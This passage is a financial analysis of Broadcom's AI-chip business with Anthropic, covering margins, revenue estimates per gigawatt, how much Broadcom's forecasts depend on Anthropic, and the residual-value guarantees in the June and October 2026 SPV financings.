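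Broadcom changed course in June 2026, when Tan answered a question about racks and chips from Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank with "No rack. It's all chips." His finance chief, Kirsten Spears, agreed that Broadcom was only in the chip business. Tan's answer in the transcript did not limit the change to some customers, but press accounts did. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that Broadcom planned to sell only chips to some customers. Tech Times' *Broadcom Pivots to Chips Only* (2026) also limited the change to some customers, and called it a retreat from an earlier plan to supply complete systems.

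The machines still need racks, so another company has to supply the remaining parts and assemble them. That may be why Epoch AI wrote in August that the SPV was buying racks. The SPV can own complete racks even if Broadcom made only the chips, but then part of the borrowed money goes to other manufacturers. Nobody on the June call restated Anthropic's $21 billion of orders in chips-only terms. If the switch to chips only applied to those orders, Broadcom's revenue from them would be lower than the original figures, but its profit would fall only slightly.

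Selling only chips did not stop the company's gross margin from falling. It was 77.1 percent in the quarter before the June call, and Broadcom forecast about 74 percent for the next. Spears attributed the drop to the mix between semiconductors and software, which has a gross margin of 93 percent against roughly 70 percent for chips. Her own forecasts do not bear this out. Software's share of revenue was due to slip only from 32 to 30 percent, which would lower the overall margin by about half a percentage point:

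(32.4% − 30.3%) × (93% − 70%) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

The margin was forecast to drop by about three points. If the software margin held steady, the semiconductor margin had to fall from about 70 percent to about 66. When Seymore pressed her on the gap, Spears acknowledged that TPUs earn lower margins than networking chips and would put downward pressure on the average as their sales grew. Broadcom has to buy the memory inside each TPU, which is probably one reason TPU margins are lower.

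This matters less to shareholders than it may seem, because Broadcom expected its operating margin, which also accounts for research and office costs, to stay at about 67 percent. Those costs were hardly growing while revenue rose rapidly. But Broadcom earns less profit on a dollar of sales to Anthropic than on a dollar of software or networking sales, and analysts have to allow for that when they forecast its profit.

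### From gigawatts to dollars

Anthropic blacked out the prices of its TPU equipment in the contracts it published, as Rijo found. Outsiders therefore have to estimate what 3.5 gigawatts is worth. The first financing, of about $35 billion, gives a starting point. Counting it as exactly 1 gigawatt:

3.5 gigawatts × $35 billion per gigawatt = $122.5 billion

This is close to the $125.2 billion that Anthropic committed to its five-year TPU lease. The match may be a coincidence, because lease payments normally include interest as well as the price of the equipment, and the lease may cover a different amount of capacity.

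The $35 billion per gigawatt figure is probably too high, because the financing covered more than 1 gigawatt. If the financed TPUs filled all 1.43 gigawatts at Fluidstack's five sites, the cost would be about $24.5 billion per gigawatt, and 3.5 gigawatts would cost about $86 billion.

Either way, the result estimates what buyers pay for complete systems, and Broadcom's share is smaller. On the June call, Joshua Buchalter of the bank TD Cowen recalled that Broadcom had previously cited $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, and Tan did not dispute the range. At that rate, 3.5 gigawatts would be worth $52.5 billion to $70 billion to Broadcom. Anthropic's 2025 orders suggest a slightly higher rate, if the $21 billion covered the 1 gigawatt due in 2026, but Broadcom was still selling whole racks when Anthropic placed those orders. Morningstar's *Broadcom* used a much lower rate of $10 billion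 per gigawatt, based on $200 billion for the 20 gigawatts planned for Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Basis for the estimate | Per gigawatt | For 3.5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| First financing, counted as 1 gigawatt | $35 billion | $122.5 billion |
| First financing, spread over 1.43 gigawatts | $24.5 billion | $86 billion |
| Anthropic's 2025 rack orders, counted as 1 gigawatt | $21 billion | $73.5 billion |
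| Range that Buchalter recalled | $15–20 billion | $52.5–70 billion |
| Morningstar | $10 billion | $35 billion |

The highest estimate is three and a half times the lowest. Much of the gap between the top and the middle of the table probably comes from equipment that other companies make and any money the SPV borrowed for fees and reserves. Roughly $50 billion to $75 billion seems the most reasonable range for Broadcom's revenue, though it assumes that prices don't change.

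On the same call, Tan first told Ben Reitzes of the research firm Melius that dollars per gigawatt were "relatively stable", because each new chip costs more but also draws more power, so a gigawatt runs fewer of them. He later told Buchalter that Broadcom's content per gigawatt would increase because new chips came with more memory and built-in general-purpose processors. Both can be true if the price per gigawatt holds steady within one generation of chips and rises with the next. The April agreement is for next-generation TPUs, so Ironwood prices may understate its value.

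Each of these sums covers more than one year. The April capacity starts to arrive in 2027, and the filing gave no date for the last delivery. Tan expected Broadcom's 2027 shipments to all customers to come mostly in the second half of the year. Broadcom's fiscal 2027 ends around the start of November, so equipment delivered in December 2027 will count towards fiscal 2028, even if Anthropic ordered it long before the IPO.

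## How far Broadcom's forecasts rest on Anthropic

Broadcom expects its AI revenue to double in fiscal 2027 and again in fiscal 2028. About half of the computing capacity behind those forecasts is for Anthropic. Hock Tan gave that capacity in gigawatts, not dollars, so outsiders have to estimate how much revenue Broadcom would lose if Anthropic bought less.

### AI revenue by quarter

VectorShift puts Broadcom's AI revenue at $8.4 billion for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, and MarketBeat puts it at $10.8 billion for the second. Broadcom (2026) reported $16.7 billion for the third quarter, which ended on 2 August, and forecast $21.7 billion for the fourth. It plans to publish its fourth-quarter results on 9 December.

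| Period | AI revenue | Growth on the previous quarter or year |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter, fiscal 2026 | $8.4 billion | |
| Second quarter | $10.8 billion | 29% |
| Third quarter | $16.7 billion | 54% |
| Fourth quarter (forecast) | $21.7 billion | 30% |
| Fiscal 2026 (forecast) | $58 billion | 186% |
| Fiscal 2027 (forecast) | about $115 billion | 98% |
| Fiscal 2028 (forecast) | $230 billion | 100% |

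Broadcom's recent forecasts have been somewhat low. Analysts had expected $15.9 billion for the third quarter, according to The Star's *Broadcom forecasts explosive AI chip growth* (2026), and Broadcom beat that by 5 percent. It then raised its fiscal 2026 forecast from $56 billion to $58 billion. It also raised its fiscal 2027 forecast, which had been "over" $100 billion, according to The Standard's *Broadcom raises AI chip forecast as Big Tech keeps writing bigger checks*.

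The 2027 forecast is less of a leap than a doubling suggests, because sales grew so much during 2026. If Broadcom merely repeated its expected fourth quarter four times, it would earn:

$21.7 billion × 4 = $86.8 billion

That is three-quarters of $115 billion, and steady growth of about 12 percent a quarter would make up the difference. To reach $230 billion the year after, growth would have to rise to about 23 percent a quarter. The last quarter of fiscal 2028 would then bring in around $76 billion, more than all of fiscal 2026. Actual growth will be less even. Tan expects most of the 2027 shipments in the second half of the year, which would give Broadcom a higher starting point for 2028.

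Broadcom has backed these forecasts with binding commitments to buy goods and services, mainly inventory. Its quarterly report for the period to 3 May listed commitments of $55.2 billion for fiscal 2027 and $72.9 billion for fiscal 2028. Its chips earned a gross margin of about 67 percent in the third quarter. At that margin, $115 billion of sales would cost $38 billion to supply, and $230 billion would cost $76 billion. The comparison is rough because TPUs cost more to supply than the average Broadcom chip. Still, by May Broadcom had apparently ordered most of what it needed for both years. The commitments make Tan's claim to have secured supply more credible, but Broadcom would still owe its suppliers if a large customer cut its orders.

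### What Tan expects from each customer

On the 2 September call, Tan went through his main customers' plans one by one. Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* has the full transcript.

| Customer | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 gigawatt | 5 more gigawatts | 10 more gigawatts |
| OpenAI | First shipments | 1.3 gigawatts | Over 5 gigawatts |
| Meta | First volume shipments of its current chip | Part of 3 gigawatts | Rest of the 3 gigawatts |
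| Google | High-volume shipments | Tens of billions of dollars of TPUs | Tens of billions of dollars of TPUs |

Tan said Anthropic was on track to become Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer in 2027 and to remain so in 2028, even with Google's purchases growing. His expectations for Anthropic had risen quickly. In March he had forecast a little over 3 gigawatts for 2027, according to VectorShift.

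OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, began shipping in the third quarter, and Tan expects OpenAI to be Broadcom's second-largest customer by 2028. Meta is due to receive three generations of its MTIA accelerator by the end of 2027. For Google, Tan gave the yearly value of the TPUs it will buy under its long-term supply agreement, but no figure in gigawatts. He did not name Broadcom's two other custom-chip customers or give figures for them.

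Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, added up the plans on the call. He got about 10 gigawatts for 2027, including about 6 for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, and about 20 gigawatts for 2028, including about 15 for the two companies. Tan agreed that the total was 30 gigawatts.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also the only two of the six customers for whom Broadcom has arranged outside financing. Tan described the other four as secure enough to pay for their own chips. Anthropic and OpenAI together account for about 60 percent of the capacity in Broadcom's forecast for 2027 and about 75 percent in 2028, so the forecast depends more on outside financing in the second year. OpenAI accounts for only about an eighth of the 2027 capacity, so a delay to its IPO matters much less for that year's forecast than for the next. Tan told analysts that Anthropic's credit standing would change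 with its IPO, and that he had "less clarity" about OpenAI.

Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* takes a more favourable view of this group of customers, arguing that with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all buying, Broadcom depends less on any one of them, though it has more manufacturing, financing and delivery schedules to manage. Having several large customers does help if, for example, one of Meta's chips runs late, but it offers limited protection when one customer takes half the capacity. TrendForce reported analysts' concern about concentration in December 2025, when Broadcom had five AI customers. Broadcom has since added a sixth, but now relies more on the largest.

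### Anthropic's share in dollars

Rasgon then divided Broadcom's revenue forecasts by the gigawatts, which gave $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. Tan replied that customers would probably have "somewhat less" than the full 30 gigawatts running within the two fiscal years, because they first need finished buildings with power. Later in the call, he put Broadcom's revenue at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, well above the $15 billion to $20 billion that an analyst had recalled in June.

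These answers are hard to reconcile. Broadcom's forecasts for the two years add up to $345 billion. At Tan's prices, that pays for only:

$345 billion ÷ $30 billion = 11.5 gigawatts

$345 billion ÷ $20 billion = 17.3 gigawatts

Either amount is far below 30. The same problem arises with Anthropic alone. Its 5 gigawatts in 2027 would be worth at least $100 billion, leaving no more than $15 billion of the $115 billion for everyone else, when Google alone is expected to spend tens of billions. Either Broadcom earns much less per gigawatt than Tan said, or it expects to deliver much of the listed capacity after the fiscal years in question. If the capacity is arriving later, Anthropic could postpone a gigawatt or two without causing Broadcom to miss its forecast.

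Because the price is so uncertain, Anthropic's share of the capacity is a better starting point. Anthropic accounts for five of the 10 gigawatts, and half of the $115 billion in AI revenue forecast for 2027 is $57.5 billion. This assumes that every customer's gigawatt brings in the same revenue and that every customer's capacity is equally late. The $57.5 billion probably overstates Anthropic's part, since Broadcom also sells networking chips to companies that don't buy its accelerators. Custom accelerators made up 73 percent of AI revenue in the third quarter. If that share held in 2027, they would bring in about $84 billion, and Anthropic's half would be $42 billion, plus revenue from any networking equipment it needed.

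Analysts' and investors' figures fall in roughly the same range. Insider Monkey reported that Macquarie estimated a $40 billion Anthropic opportunity, which would be 35 percent of the forecast if it refers to fiscal 2027 sales. Stephanie Link said the October financing had secured about $60 billion of Broadcom's 2027 revenue, which would be 52 percent. For that to be right, nearly all of the $63 billion would have to reach Broadcom within one fiscal year, and some of it may arrive later. For 2026, Mizuho estimated $21 billion from Anthropic, or 36 percent of the expected $58 billion, though its estimate probably counts whole racks and not just chips.

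Anthropic probably accounts for between a third and a half of Broadcom's AI revenue in fiscal 2027. Its share is larger if you include the TPUs that Broadcom sells to Google and Google rents to Anthropic.

Morningstar's 2028 forecast depended less on Anthropic carrying out its full plan. Before the September call, Morningstar forecast that Broadcom's AI revenue would be $125 billion in fiscal 2027, more than Broadcom now forecasts, but only $200 billion in 2028. It treated the full 20 gigawatts planned for OpenAI and Anthropic as a reason revenue could exceed its forecast. Broadcom's 2028 forecast is $30 billion higher, so it leaves less room for either company to fall short of its plans.

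### If Anthropic takes a third less

Suppose Anthropic accounts for half of the 2027 forecast and then buys a third less than planned:

$115 billion × 1/2 = $57.5 billion expected from Anthropic

$57.5 billion × 1/3 = $19.2 billion lost

$115 billion − $19.2 billion = $95.8 billion left

Broadcom would lose 17 percent of its forecast. AI revenue would still grow by 65 percent over fiscal 2026, but it would fall short even of the "over $100 billion" that Broadcom was forecasting before September. If Anthropic's share were smaller, the loss would be proportionally smaller.

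| Assumed sales to Anthropic | Share of $115 billion | Lost if Anthropic takes a third less | AI revenue left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion (Macquarie's figure) | 35% | $13.3 billion | $101.7 billion |
| $57.5 billion (half of capacity) | 50% | $19.2 billion | $95.8 billion |
| $60 billion (Link's figure) | 52% | $20 billion | $95 billion |

Profit would fall by a smaller percentage than revenue, because AI chips earn less per dollar of sales than software. If the gross margin on the lost $19.2 billion were 60 percent, Broadcom's gross profit would fall by $11.5 billion. Assuming no change in other costs, the 16 percent tax rate Broadcom expects for 2026 and about 4.94 billion shares, earnings would fall by roughly $2 a share, a tenth of the $19.47 that analysts expected for the year.

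Other customers might take some of the chips that Anthropic didn't buy. Tan said demand for 2027 exceeded the $115 billion forecast, and Vivek Arya of Bank of America noted on the call that Google still said it was short of supply. Google and Anthropic use the same TPUs, so Broadcom could redirect finished chips from Anthropic to Google. OpenAI and Meta have their own designs and couldn't use those chips, but with enough notice Broadcom could give them more of its factory capacity and memory supply.

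How much this helps depends on why Anthropic bought less. If its data centres were late, Google would probably want the chips. If businesses were spending less on AI, Google might be cutting its own orders too, and Broadcom would still have to meet its purchase commitments.

### Other chips Anthropic could use

Anthropic already uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, so it could shift work to either without adopting a new kind of chip, and Amazon has a strong incentive to promote Trainium. The $125.2 billion TPU lease limits how far Anthropic can move away from TPUs in the next few years, but Anthropic has more freedom over capacity it has not yet committed to, which may include much of the 10 gigawatts Tan expects in 2028.

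Arya raised this problem on the call. He said the AI developers often depend on cloud companies for buildings and power, and those companies may prefer other chips. He asked why Tan was certain that Broadcom would get the business. Tan conceded that Anthropic and OpenAI were using other companies' clouds for now, but said that in the long run they would run their own data centres and choose chips for cost and performance. This is a reasonable account of where both companies want to go, but it is a weaker answer about 2027, and Tan did not mention Trainium.

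Tan was more direct about Nvidia. He said a custom accelerator could match or beat a GPU on a customer's own work at less than half the cost, and that the newest TPU was at least comparable to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest generation. Rasgon had mentioned a rival's figure of about $40 billion per gigawatt, and Tan took the gap as proof of his point. But his own range of $20 billion to $30 billion is half to three-quarters of that figure, not less than half, and the two companies may not be counting the same equipment.

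Tan's best evidence also comes from a different customer, OpenAI. He cited its results with Jalapeño to argue that a chip developed for one company's models will outperform any GPU. Anthropic doesn't have such a chip. Google's TPUs run Claude well enough for Anthropic to order gigawatts of them, but they give Anthropic less of the advantage Tan described.

Anthropic could also rent more TPUs from Google. This would hurt Broadcom only if Google got them from another supplier, such as MediaTek, which is working on a version of the TPU, or Marvell, which recently signed a custom-chip deal with Google. Tan said Broadcom was already shipping its current TPU, while MediaTek's, which Google had started earlier, was not yet shipping. Morningstar expects Google to use a second supplier but thinks Broadcom will keep most of the TPU business for at least five years.

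Anthropic could also develop its own chip, but that threat is more distant. Some large companies do the detailed design work themselves and deal directly with the factory, an approach the industry calls customer-owned tooling. Broadcom's managers forcefully dismissed this approach as a competitor in March, VectorShift reported. Tan nevertheless said in September that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI would want chips made for their own needs. OpenAI hired Broadcom to help develop its chip, and Anthropic could do the same. Broadcom would then keep the customer and lose only the TPU sales. Tan said OpenAI had been working on its chip for two or three years, so a chip that Anthropic started now would be unlikely to affect fiscal 2027 and might not matter until the end of fiscal 2028.

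### Slower sales and late buildings

Anthropic will need far more revenue to use everything Tan expects it to buy. He told analysts that an AI developer could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt. Anthropic would have 16 gigawatts of TPUs by the end of 2028 on his figures, so at that rate it would be earning:

16 gigawatts × $30 billion = $480 billion a year

That is seven times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and it leaves out anything Anthropic earns from Trainium chips and GPUs. Some of the capacity will go to training new models, which earns nothing directly, so the actual figure could be much lower.

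Anthropic can fall far short of Tan's number and still pay for the chips it has. Even at the highest estimate from the first financing, equipment costs $35 billion per gigawatt, or $7 billion a year when spread over five years, before interest, buildings and electricity. Slower sales are a bigger threat to future orders, because if Anthropic had spare capacity, it would have little reason to lease another 10 gigawatts, even with cash from the IPO.

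Broadcom lists the loss of significant customers, and changes in the timing and size of their orders, among the risks to its results. Tan has responded to worries about demand by saying that his customers want more chips than he has promised to ship. MarketBeat reported that Broadcom's AI bookings exceeded $30 billion in the second quarter, nearly three times that quarter's AI revenue, which supports his claim for the near term.

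Construction delays worry Tan more. William Stein of Truist asked how much the forecast allowed for them. Tan said Broadcom checks which sites each customer has before it counts an order, and that the forecast already reflects those checks. He told another analyst that sites determine when capacity can start working.

Manufacturing could also cause delays. Besides substrates and high-bandwidth memory, the possible constraints Tan named were advanced silicon and the ordinary memory in AI servers, which customers often have to obtain themselves. Broadcom plans to start making substrates at its own Singapore factory in fiscal 2027. A shortage of any one of these parts can leave an AI data centre idle, so Broadcom's purchase commitments don't protect the company from shortages of parts it doesn't supply.

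A delay moves revenue to a later year without necessarily reducing it. On the steady path to $115 billion, Broadcom would take in about $34 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2027, again assuming that half comes from Anthropic. If construction delays pushed all of Anthropic's deliveries for that quarter into the next one, Broadcom would miss its 2027 forecast by about $17 billion, almost as much as if Anthropic had cancelled a third of its purchases for the year. Most of that revenue would come a few months later, in fiscal 2028, provided that Anthropic still wanted the chips.

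## How lenders pay for the chips, and what Broadcom guarantees

Anthropic pays for its leased TPUs over about five years, but Broadcom collects the price around the time of delivery because outside lenders finance the purchase. To persuade the lenders, Broadcom promised to cover part of their loss if Anthropic stops paying and the chips then sell for too little to repay them. Under the two 2026 deals, that promise could in theory cost Broadcom more than $72 billion.

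### From the loan to the rent

In each deal, a special purpose vehicle (SPV) borrows from banks and investment funds and buys the equipment as it arrives. Broadcom is then paid and can record the sale. The SPV owns the chips and rents them to Anthropic, using the rent to pay interest and gradually repay the loans. The lenders hold a lien, a legal claim that lets them take and sell the chips if the SPV doesn't repay the loans.

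Suppose the SPV borrows $100 at 7 percent (an invented rate) to buy equipment, and repays it in five equal yearly amounts. To cover the repayments, Anthropic's rent would have to be at least $24.39 a year, or about $122 over the five years, including about $22 in interest.

Lenders are safer with this arrangement than with an ordinary unsecured loan to Anthropic. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its other creditors could not claim chips that it never owned. Under US bankruptcy law, Anthropic could keep the lease if it made up the missed payments, or it could return the chips. An AI company can't earn much without computers, so if Anthropic were trying to survive, it would probably pay this rent before many of its other bills. The lenders face more risk if Anthropic ends up with more computers than it can use.

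The SPV's borrowing sits on its own books, not on those of the company that set it up, as Dina (2026) explains in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*. Anthropic still owes the rent, and US accounting rules require companies to record most long leases as liabilities. Broadcom's promise is easier to overlook because it isn't counted in the company's own borrowing, which was $66.7 billion in May. Broadcom reported the October deal to the SEC under the item for direct financial obligations and certain off-balance-sheet arrangements, according to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026).

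Broadcom got into this business partly because its customers pushed for it. In its quarterly report for the period to 3 May, Broadcom said that some AI customers might be short of capital. Large customers had asked to lease its accelerators, or asked Broadcom to buy complete racks and lease those to them. Broadcom warned that such arrangements could leave it with less revenue or cash than investors expected, and with more risk if a customer defaulted.

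### The $35 billion deal in June

On 8 June 2026 Broadcom arranged for the investment firm Apollo to take over some agreements to buy AI racks and the related leases to a customer. The wording suggests that Broadcom had been due to buy the racks and lease them out itself. By passing the contracts to Apollo, Broadcom could get paid much sooner, though it would keep part of the risk.

Broadcom (2026) announced the arrangement on 11 June. Blackstone joined Apollo in financing it, and the three companies called their partnership AI XPV. Its first transaction was the $35 billion financing for Anthropic.

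The lenders divided the debt into tranches, which are portions with different terms and repayment priorities. Shortly before the deal closed, Augment listed the reported sizes as about $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes. Broadcom supported the senior tranches. If those are the A1 and A2 notes, it supported about $31 billion, or 87 percent of the total.

Dina, citing Bloomberg, wrote that with that support the senior tranches obtained investment-grade ratings, which lowered the cost of borrowing. An investment-grade rating means that a rating agency considers default fairly unlikely. This matters a good deal to insurers, which generally have to hold more capital against lower-rated debt. Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, said in the announcement that Blackstone was lending through its credit and insurance business.

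The rating on these notes depends heavily on Broadcom's promise, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic is a safe borrower or that the chips will hold their value. If Broadcom's rating fell, the notes' rating might fall too.

### The $63 billion deal in October

By August Broadcom was discussing a much larger financing to pay for chips for Anthropic and other companies. It would have a senior tranche of about $60 billion to $70 billion and a junior tranche of roughly $30 billion. Apollo and Blackstone were in the talks.

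The deal announced on 26 October was smaller and covered only Anthropic. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), a new SPV will buy Broadcom's accelerators and networking equipment, with deliveries expected to start in calendar 2027. Apollo was not among the lead partners. The companies did not say what happened to the rest of the money discussed in August. It may come in later deals, as William Blair's Sebastien Naji expected.

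This debt has two layers. If the SPV defaults, the first-lien lenders are repaid first from the sale of the chips, and the second-lien lenders get only what is left. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first-lien loans. Blackstone alone is providing the committed portion of the second-lien financing, which leaves room for other lenders to join later.

The announcement gave no interest rate or credit rating, and it did not show how the $63 billion was split between the two layers. Two people familiar with the deal told Reuters that the first-lien loans came to about $43.5 billion, or 69 percent, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. That leaves about $19.5 billion for the second lien.

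Naji's estimate that the equipment would meet about half of Anthropic's needs in 2027 allows a rough check on the price. Hock Tan expects Anthropic to add 5 gigawatts that year, so half is 2.5:

$63 billion ÷ 2.5 gigawatts = $25.2 billion per gigawatt

This is in the middle of the $20 billion to $30 billion range that Tan gave in September, so it fits the size of this loan better than it fits Broadcom's revenue forecast.

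| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders and arrangers | Apollo and Blackstone | Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley (first lien); Blackstone (second lien) |
| Total | About $35 billion | $63 billion |
| Senior debt | About $31 billion | About $43.5 billion |
| Junior debt | About $4.5 billion | About $19.5 billion |
| Most that Broadcom could owe | $29 billion | About $43.5 billion |
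| Broadcom's maximum as a share of the total | 83% | 69% |
| Deliveries | In stages over a little more than a year | From 2027 |
| Credit rating | Investment grade for the senior tranches | None in the announcement |

Broadcom guaranteed a smaller share of the October deal, and junior lenders took a much larger share. Either Blackstone had become more comfortable with the risk between June and October, or Broadcom had become less willing to take it on. The dollar amount Broadcom might owe still grew by half.

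### What Broadcom owes after a default

Broadcom calls its promise in the October deal "residual value support". Residual value is what equipment is still worth after some years of use. Broadcom promises that the lenders will recover a certain amount from the chips, and that it will pay any shortfall. It doesn't promise to pay Anthropic's rent month by month.

In the June deal, the sum depends on how much is outstanding when Anthropic defaults and on how much the racks then sell for:

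Broadcom's payment = 85% of the amount outstanding − sale value of the racks

If the racks sell for more than 85 percent of the amount outstanding, Broadcom pays nothing. Suppose $30 billion is outstanding and the racks sell for $15 billion:

85% × $30 billion = $25.5 billion

$25.5 billion − $15 billion = $10.5 billion

Broadcom would pay $10.5 billion, or about $2.10 per share before tax. If the racks sold for $26 billion, Broadcom would owe nothing, though the lenders would still be $4 billion short.

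| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Lenders receive in total | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $26 billion | Nothing | $26 billion | $4 billion |
| $20 billion | $5.5 billion | $25.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $15 billion | $10.5 billion | $25.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $5 billion | $20.5 billion | $25.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

The lenders take the first 15 percent of the loss, and Broadcom takes the rest. Holders of the B notes would presumably lose their money before holders of the A notes. Based on the tranche sizes reported before closing, a 15 percent loss would wipe out the B notes and a little under 3 percent of the A notes, so Broadcom's guarantee doesn't fully cover even the senior lenders.

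If the price drops below $25.5 billion in this example, Broadcom makes up the difference, so it has a strong reason to hold out for a better offer and the lenders have none. Broadcom disclosed that after a default it could arrange a sale of the racks or take over the lease, and that either step would reduce its maximum exposure. Taking over the lease would let Broadcom wait for the market to recover or rent the capacity to another AI developer, but it would have to keep paying rent in the meantime.

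The $29 billion ceiling fits the formula, since 85 percent of $35 billion is $29.75 billion. Broadcom's exposure started well below the ceiling. It rises as the SPV receives more racks and falls as Anthropic makes its lease payments, which run for five years.

In the October deal, Broadcom set its support at an amount equal to the first-lien loans. The most it could owe is therefore about $43.5 billion if Reuters' sources are right, close to the $43 billion that analysts used. The 85 percent figure doesn't apply to this deal, since 85 percent of $63 billion would be about $53.6 billion. If the chips were sold for $40 billion right after delivery, and Broadcom only had to cover the first-lien lenders' losses, it would owe $3.5 billion and the second-lien lenders would lose all $19.5 billion.

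On that reading, the October terms are more favorable to Broadcom. The chips could sell for 31 percent less than the total debt before Broadcom owed anything, compared with 15 percent in the June deal.

### How the risk changes over five years

As the racks get older, Anthropic's payments reduce the debt while the racks lose value. Broadcom is safe as long as the debt shrinks fast enough.

The table below applies the June formula to $35 billion of racks, using the invented 7 percent rate and five equal yearly payments. The SPV's real repayment schedule may differ. The "steady" columns assume the racks lose a fifth of their original price each year. The "forced sale" columns assume the racks sell for half their value in the "steady" columns.

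| Default after | Debt left | 85% of debt left | Racks' value, steady | Broadcom pays | Racks' value, forced sale | Broadcom pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $28.9 billion | $24.6 billion | $28.0 billion | Nothing | $14.0 billion | $10.6 billion |
| 2 years | $22.4 billion | $19.0 billion | $21.0 billion | Nothing | $10.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| 3 years | $15.4 billion | $13.1 billion | $14.0 billion | Nothing | $7.0 billion | $6.1 billion |
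| 4 years | $8.0 billion | $6.8 billion | $7.0 billion | Nothing | $3.5 billion | $3.3 billion |

If the racks lose value steadily, Broadcom never pays, but in the third year a sale price just 7 percent below that steadily declining value would trigger a payment. In a forced sale, Broadcom pays no matter when the default happens, and it pays the most if the default happens in the first year.

The early years matter most because the guarantee is largest then. Anthropic will also have the money from its IPO in those years, and can use it to keep up its payments through a slow period. This protects Broadcom less if Anthropic spends the money on new commitments, or if the SPV repays its lenders more slowly than in the table and leaves a large sum due at the end.

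On the same schedule, the October racks could lose about 43 percent of their price in the first year before Broadcom owed anything, compared with about 30 percent for the June racks. This assumes the SPV repays both groups of October lenders at the same pace. If it repaid the first-lien lenders faster, Broadcom would be even safer.

### Who would buy the chips

Broadcom and its lenders expect demand for computing to protect them. Tan said in the October announcement that the need for AI compute was still growing at an extraordinary pace, and Gray said much the same about both deals. Neither discussed resale prices, but if AI developers can't get enough new chips, they should be willing to pay well for used ones. William Stein of Truist saw little risk in the guarantee for a similar reason.

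The location of the racks also helps, because they will already be running in data centres with power and cooling. Another AI developer could take over a working site much sooner than it could build one, if the data centre's owner agreed. The racks would be worth less if they had to be moved.

Whether this is enough depends on why Anthropic defaulted. Its customers might have moved to a rival with better models while total demand for AI kept growing. That rival would need more computing, and Google in particular could easily use Anthropic's TPUs, so Broadcom might pay nothing.

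But Anthropic could also fail in a general slump in AI spending, when Google and the other likely buyers would have spare capacity too. Lenders call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the event that makes a borrower default also makes the collateral worth less. This case is more dangerous for Broadcom than the other. It is also a more likely cause of such a large default, since a company with Anthropic's revenue and more than $100 billion of new cash would probably not miss its rent because of one bad product.

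The amount of equipment would make a forced sale harder. The two deals cover about 3.5 gigawatts, counting the June deal as 1 gigawatt and the October deal as 2.5. That is about a third of the roughly 10 gigawatts Broadcom's customers plan to add in 2027, and selling all the equipment would put that much on the market at once.

There might not be many bidders. Nvidia's GPUs have thousands of users, but only Google and a few other large developers have much experience with TPUs at this scale. Other companies would have to adapt their software first. Google could offer a low price, knowing it was the most natural buyer, though it might also want to protect its reputation as a TPU supplier.

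If the SPV sold its used TPUs to Google at a good price, Broadcom would avoid a payment under the guarantee. But Broadcom could still lose some future sales, because Google might otherwise have ordered new TPUs.

### How fast AI chips lose value

Google has kept most of its earlier TPUs in its own data centres, so used TPUs have hardly any price history and the available evidence is indirect.

Company accounts give a rough idea of how long AI equipment stays useful. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. A five-year life would match the steady decline in the table. But that figure is an estimate of how long the owner will use a machine, and a buyer may pay less than the machine's remaining book value.

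New chip models come out much more often than every five years, and Ironwood already has a successor. If that pace continues, the leased racks will be several generations old before Anthropic finishes paying for them.

Old chips can keep working for years, but they use scarce electricity. Suppose a new chip does three times as much work as an old one for the same power. A data centre with a fixed power supply could then triple its output by replacing its old chips. The owner will keep the old chips running while new ones are hard to get, but once new ones are plentiful, the old ones may be worth very little, even if they work perfectly. The power shortage makes a working site valuable today, but it could later lower the price of the racks inside.

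Broadcom's warnings to shareholders support some caution. It described its industry as highly cyclical, with short product cycles and rapid price changes. It also warned that when a customer drops a product, Broadcom may be unable to sell it to anyone else because it is custom-made. That warning was about unsold stock rather than used racks, and TPUs carry less of this risk than most custom chips because both Google and Anthropic use them.

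The junior lenders have taken a more favourable view and risked their own money on it. Broadcom's October support covers only an amount equal to the first lien, so Blackstone stands to lose heavily if Anthropic defaults and the chips sell badly. Blackstone presumably studied both risks carefully, but it may be relying mainly on Anthropic's rent, and it should earn a higher interest rate for taking the junior position. The first-lien lenders had the same information and still got a guarantee from Broadcom.

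### What a payout would mean for Broadcom

Broadcom receives the sale price before it can owe anything under the guarantee, so a fair test compares the possible payment with its profit on the sale. If all $63 billion of the October money goes to Broadcom and it earns a gross margin of 60 percent:

$63 billion × 60% = $37.8 billion gross profit

If Anthropic defaulted right after the last delivery and the chips sold for half price, or $31.5 billion, Broadcom would owe $12 billion and keep about two-thirds of its gross profit. Broadcom is mostly risking its profit in this deal, because it would lose more than the whole gross profit only if the chips sold for less than $5.7 billion.

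The June deal looks worse by this test because it paid for complete racks, and Broadcom's support applies to their whole value, including parts that other companies made and sold. An analyst that month recalled a range of $15 billion to $20 billion for Broadcom's share of a gigawatt, which would bring in $9 billion to $12 billion of gross profit at the same margin. If the racks sold for half price with all $35 billion outstanding, Broadcom would owe about $12.3 billion, at least as much as it had earned. Its profit would be somewhat higher if the deal covered much more than 1 gigawatt.

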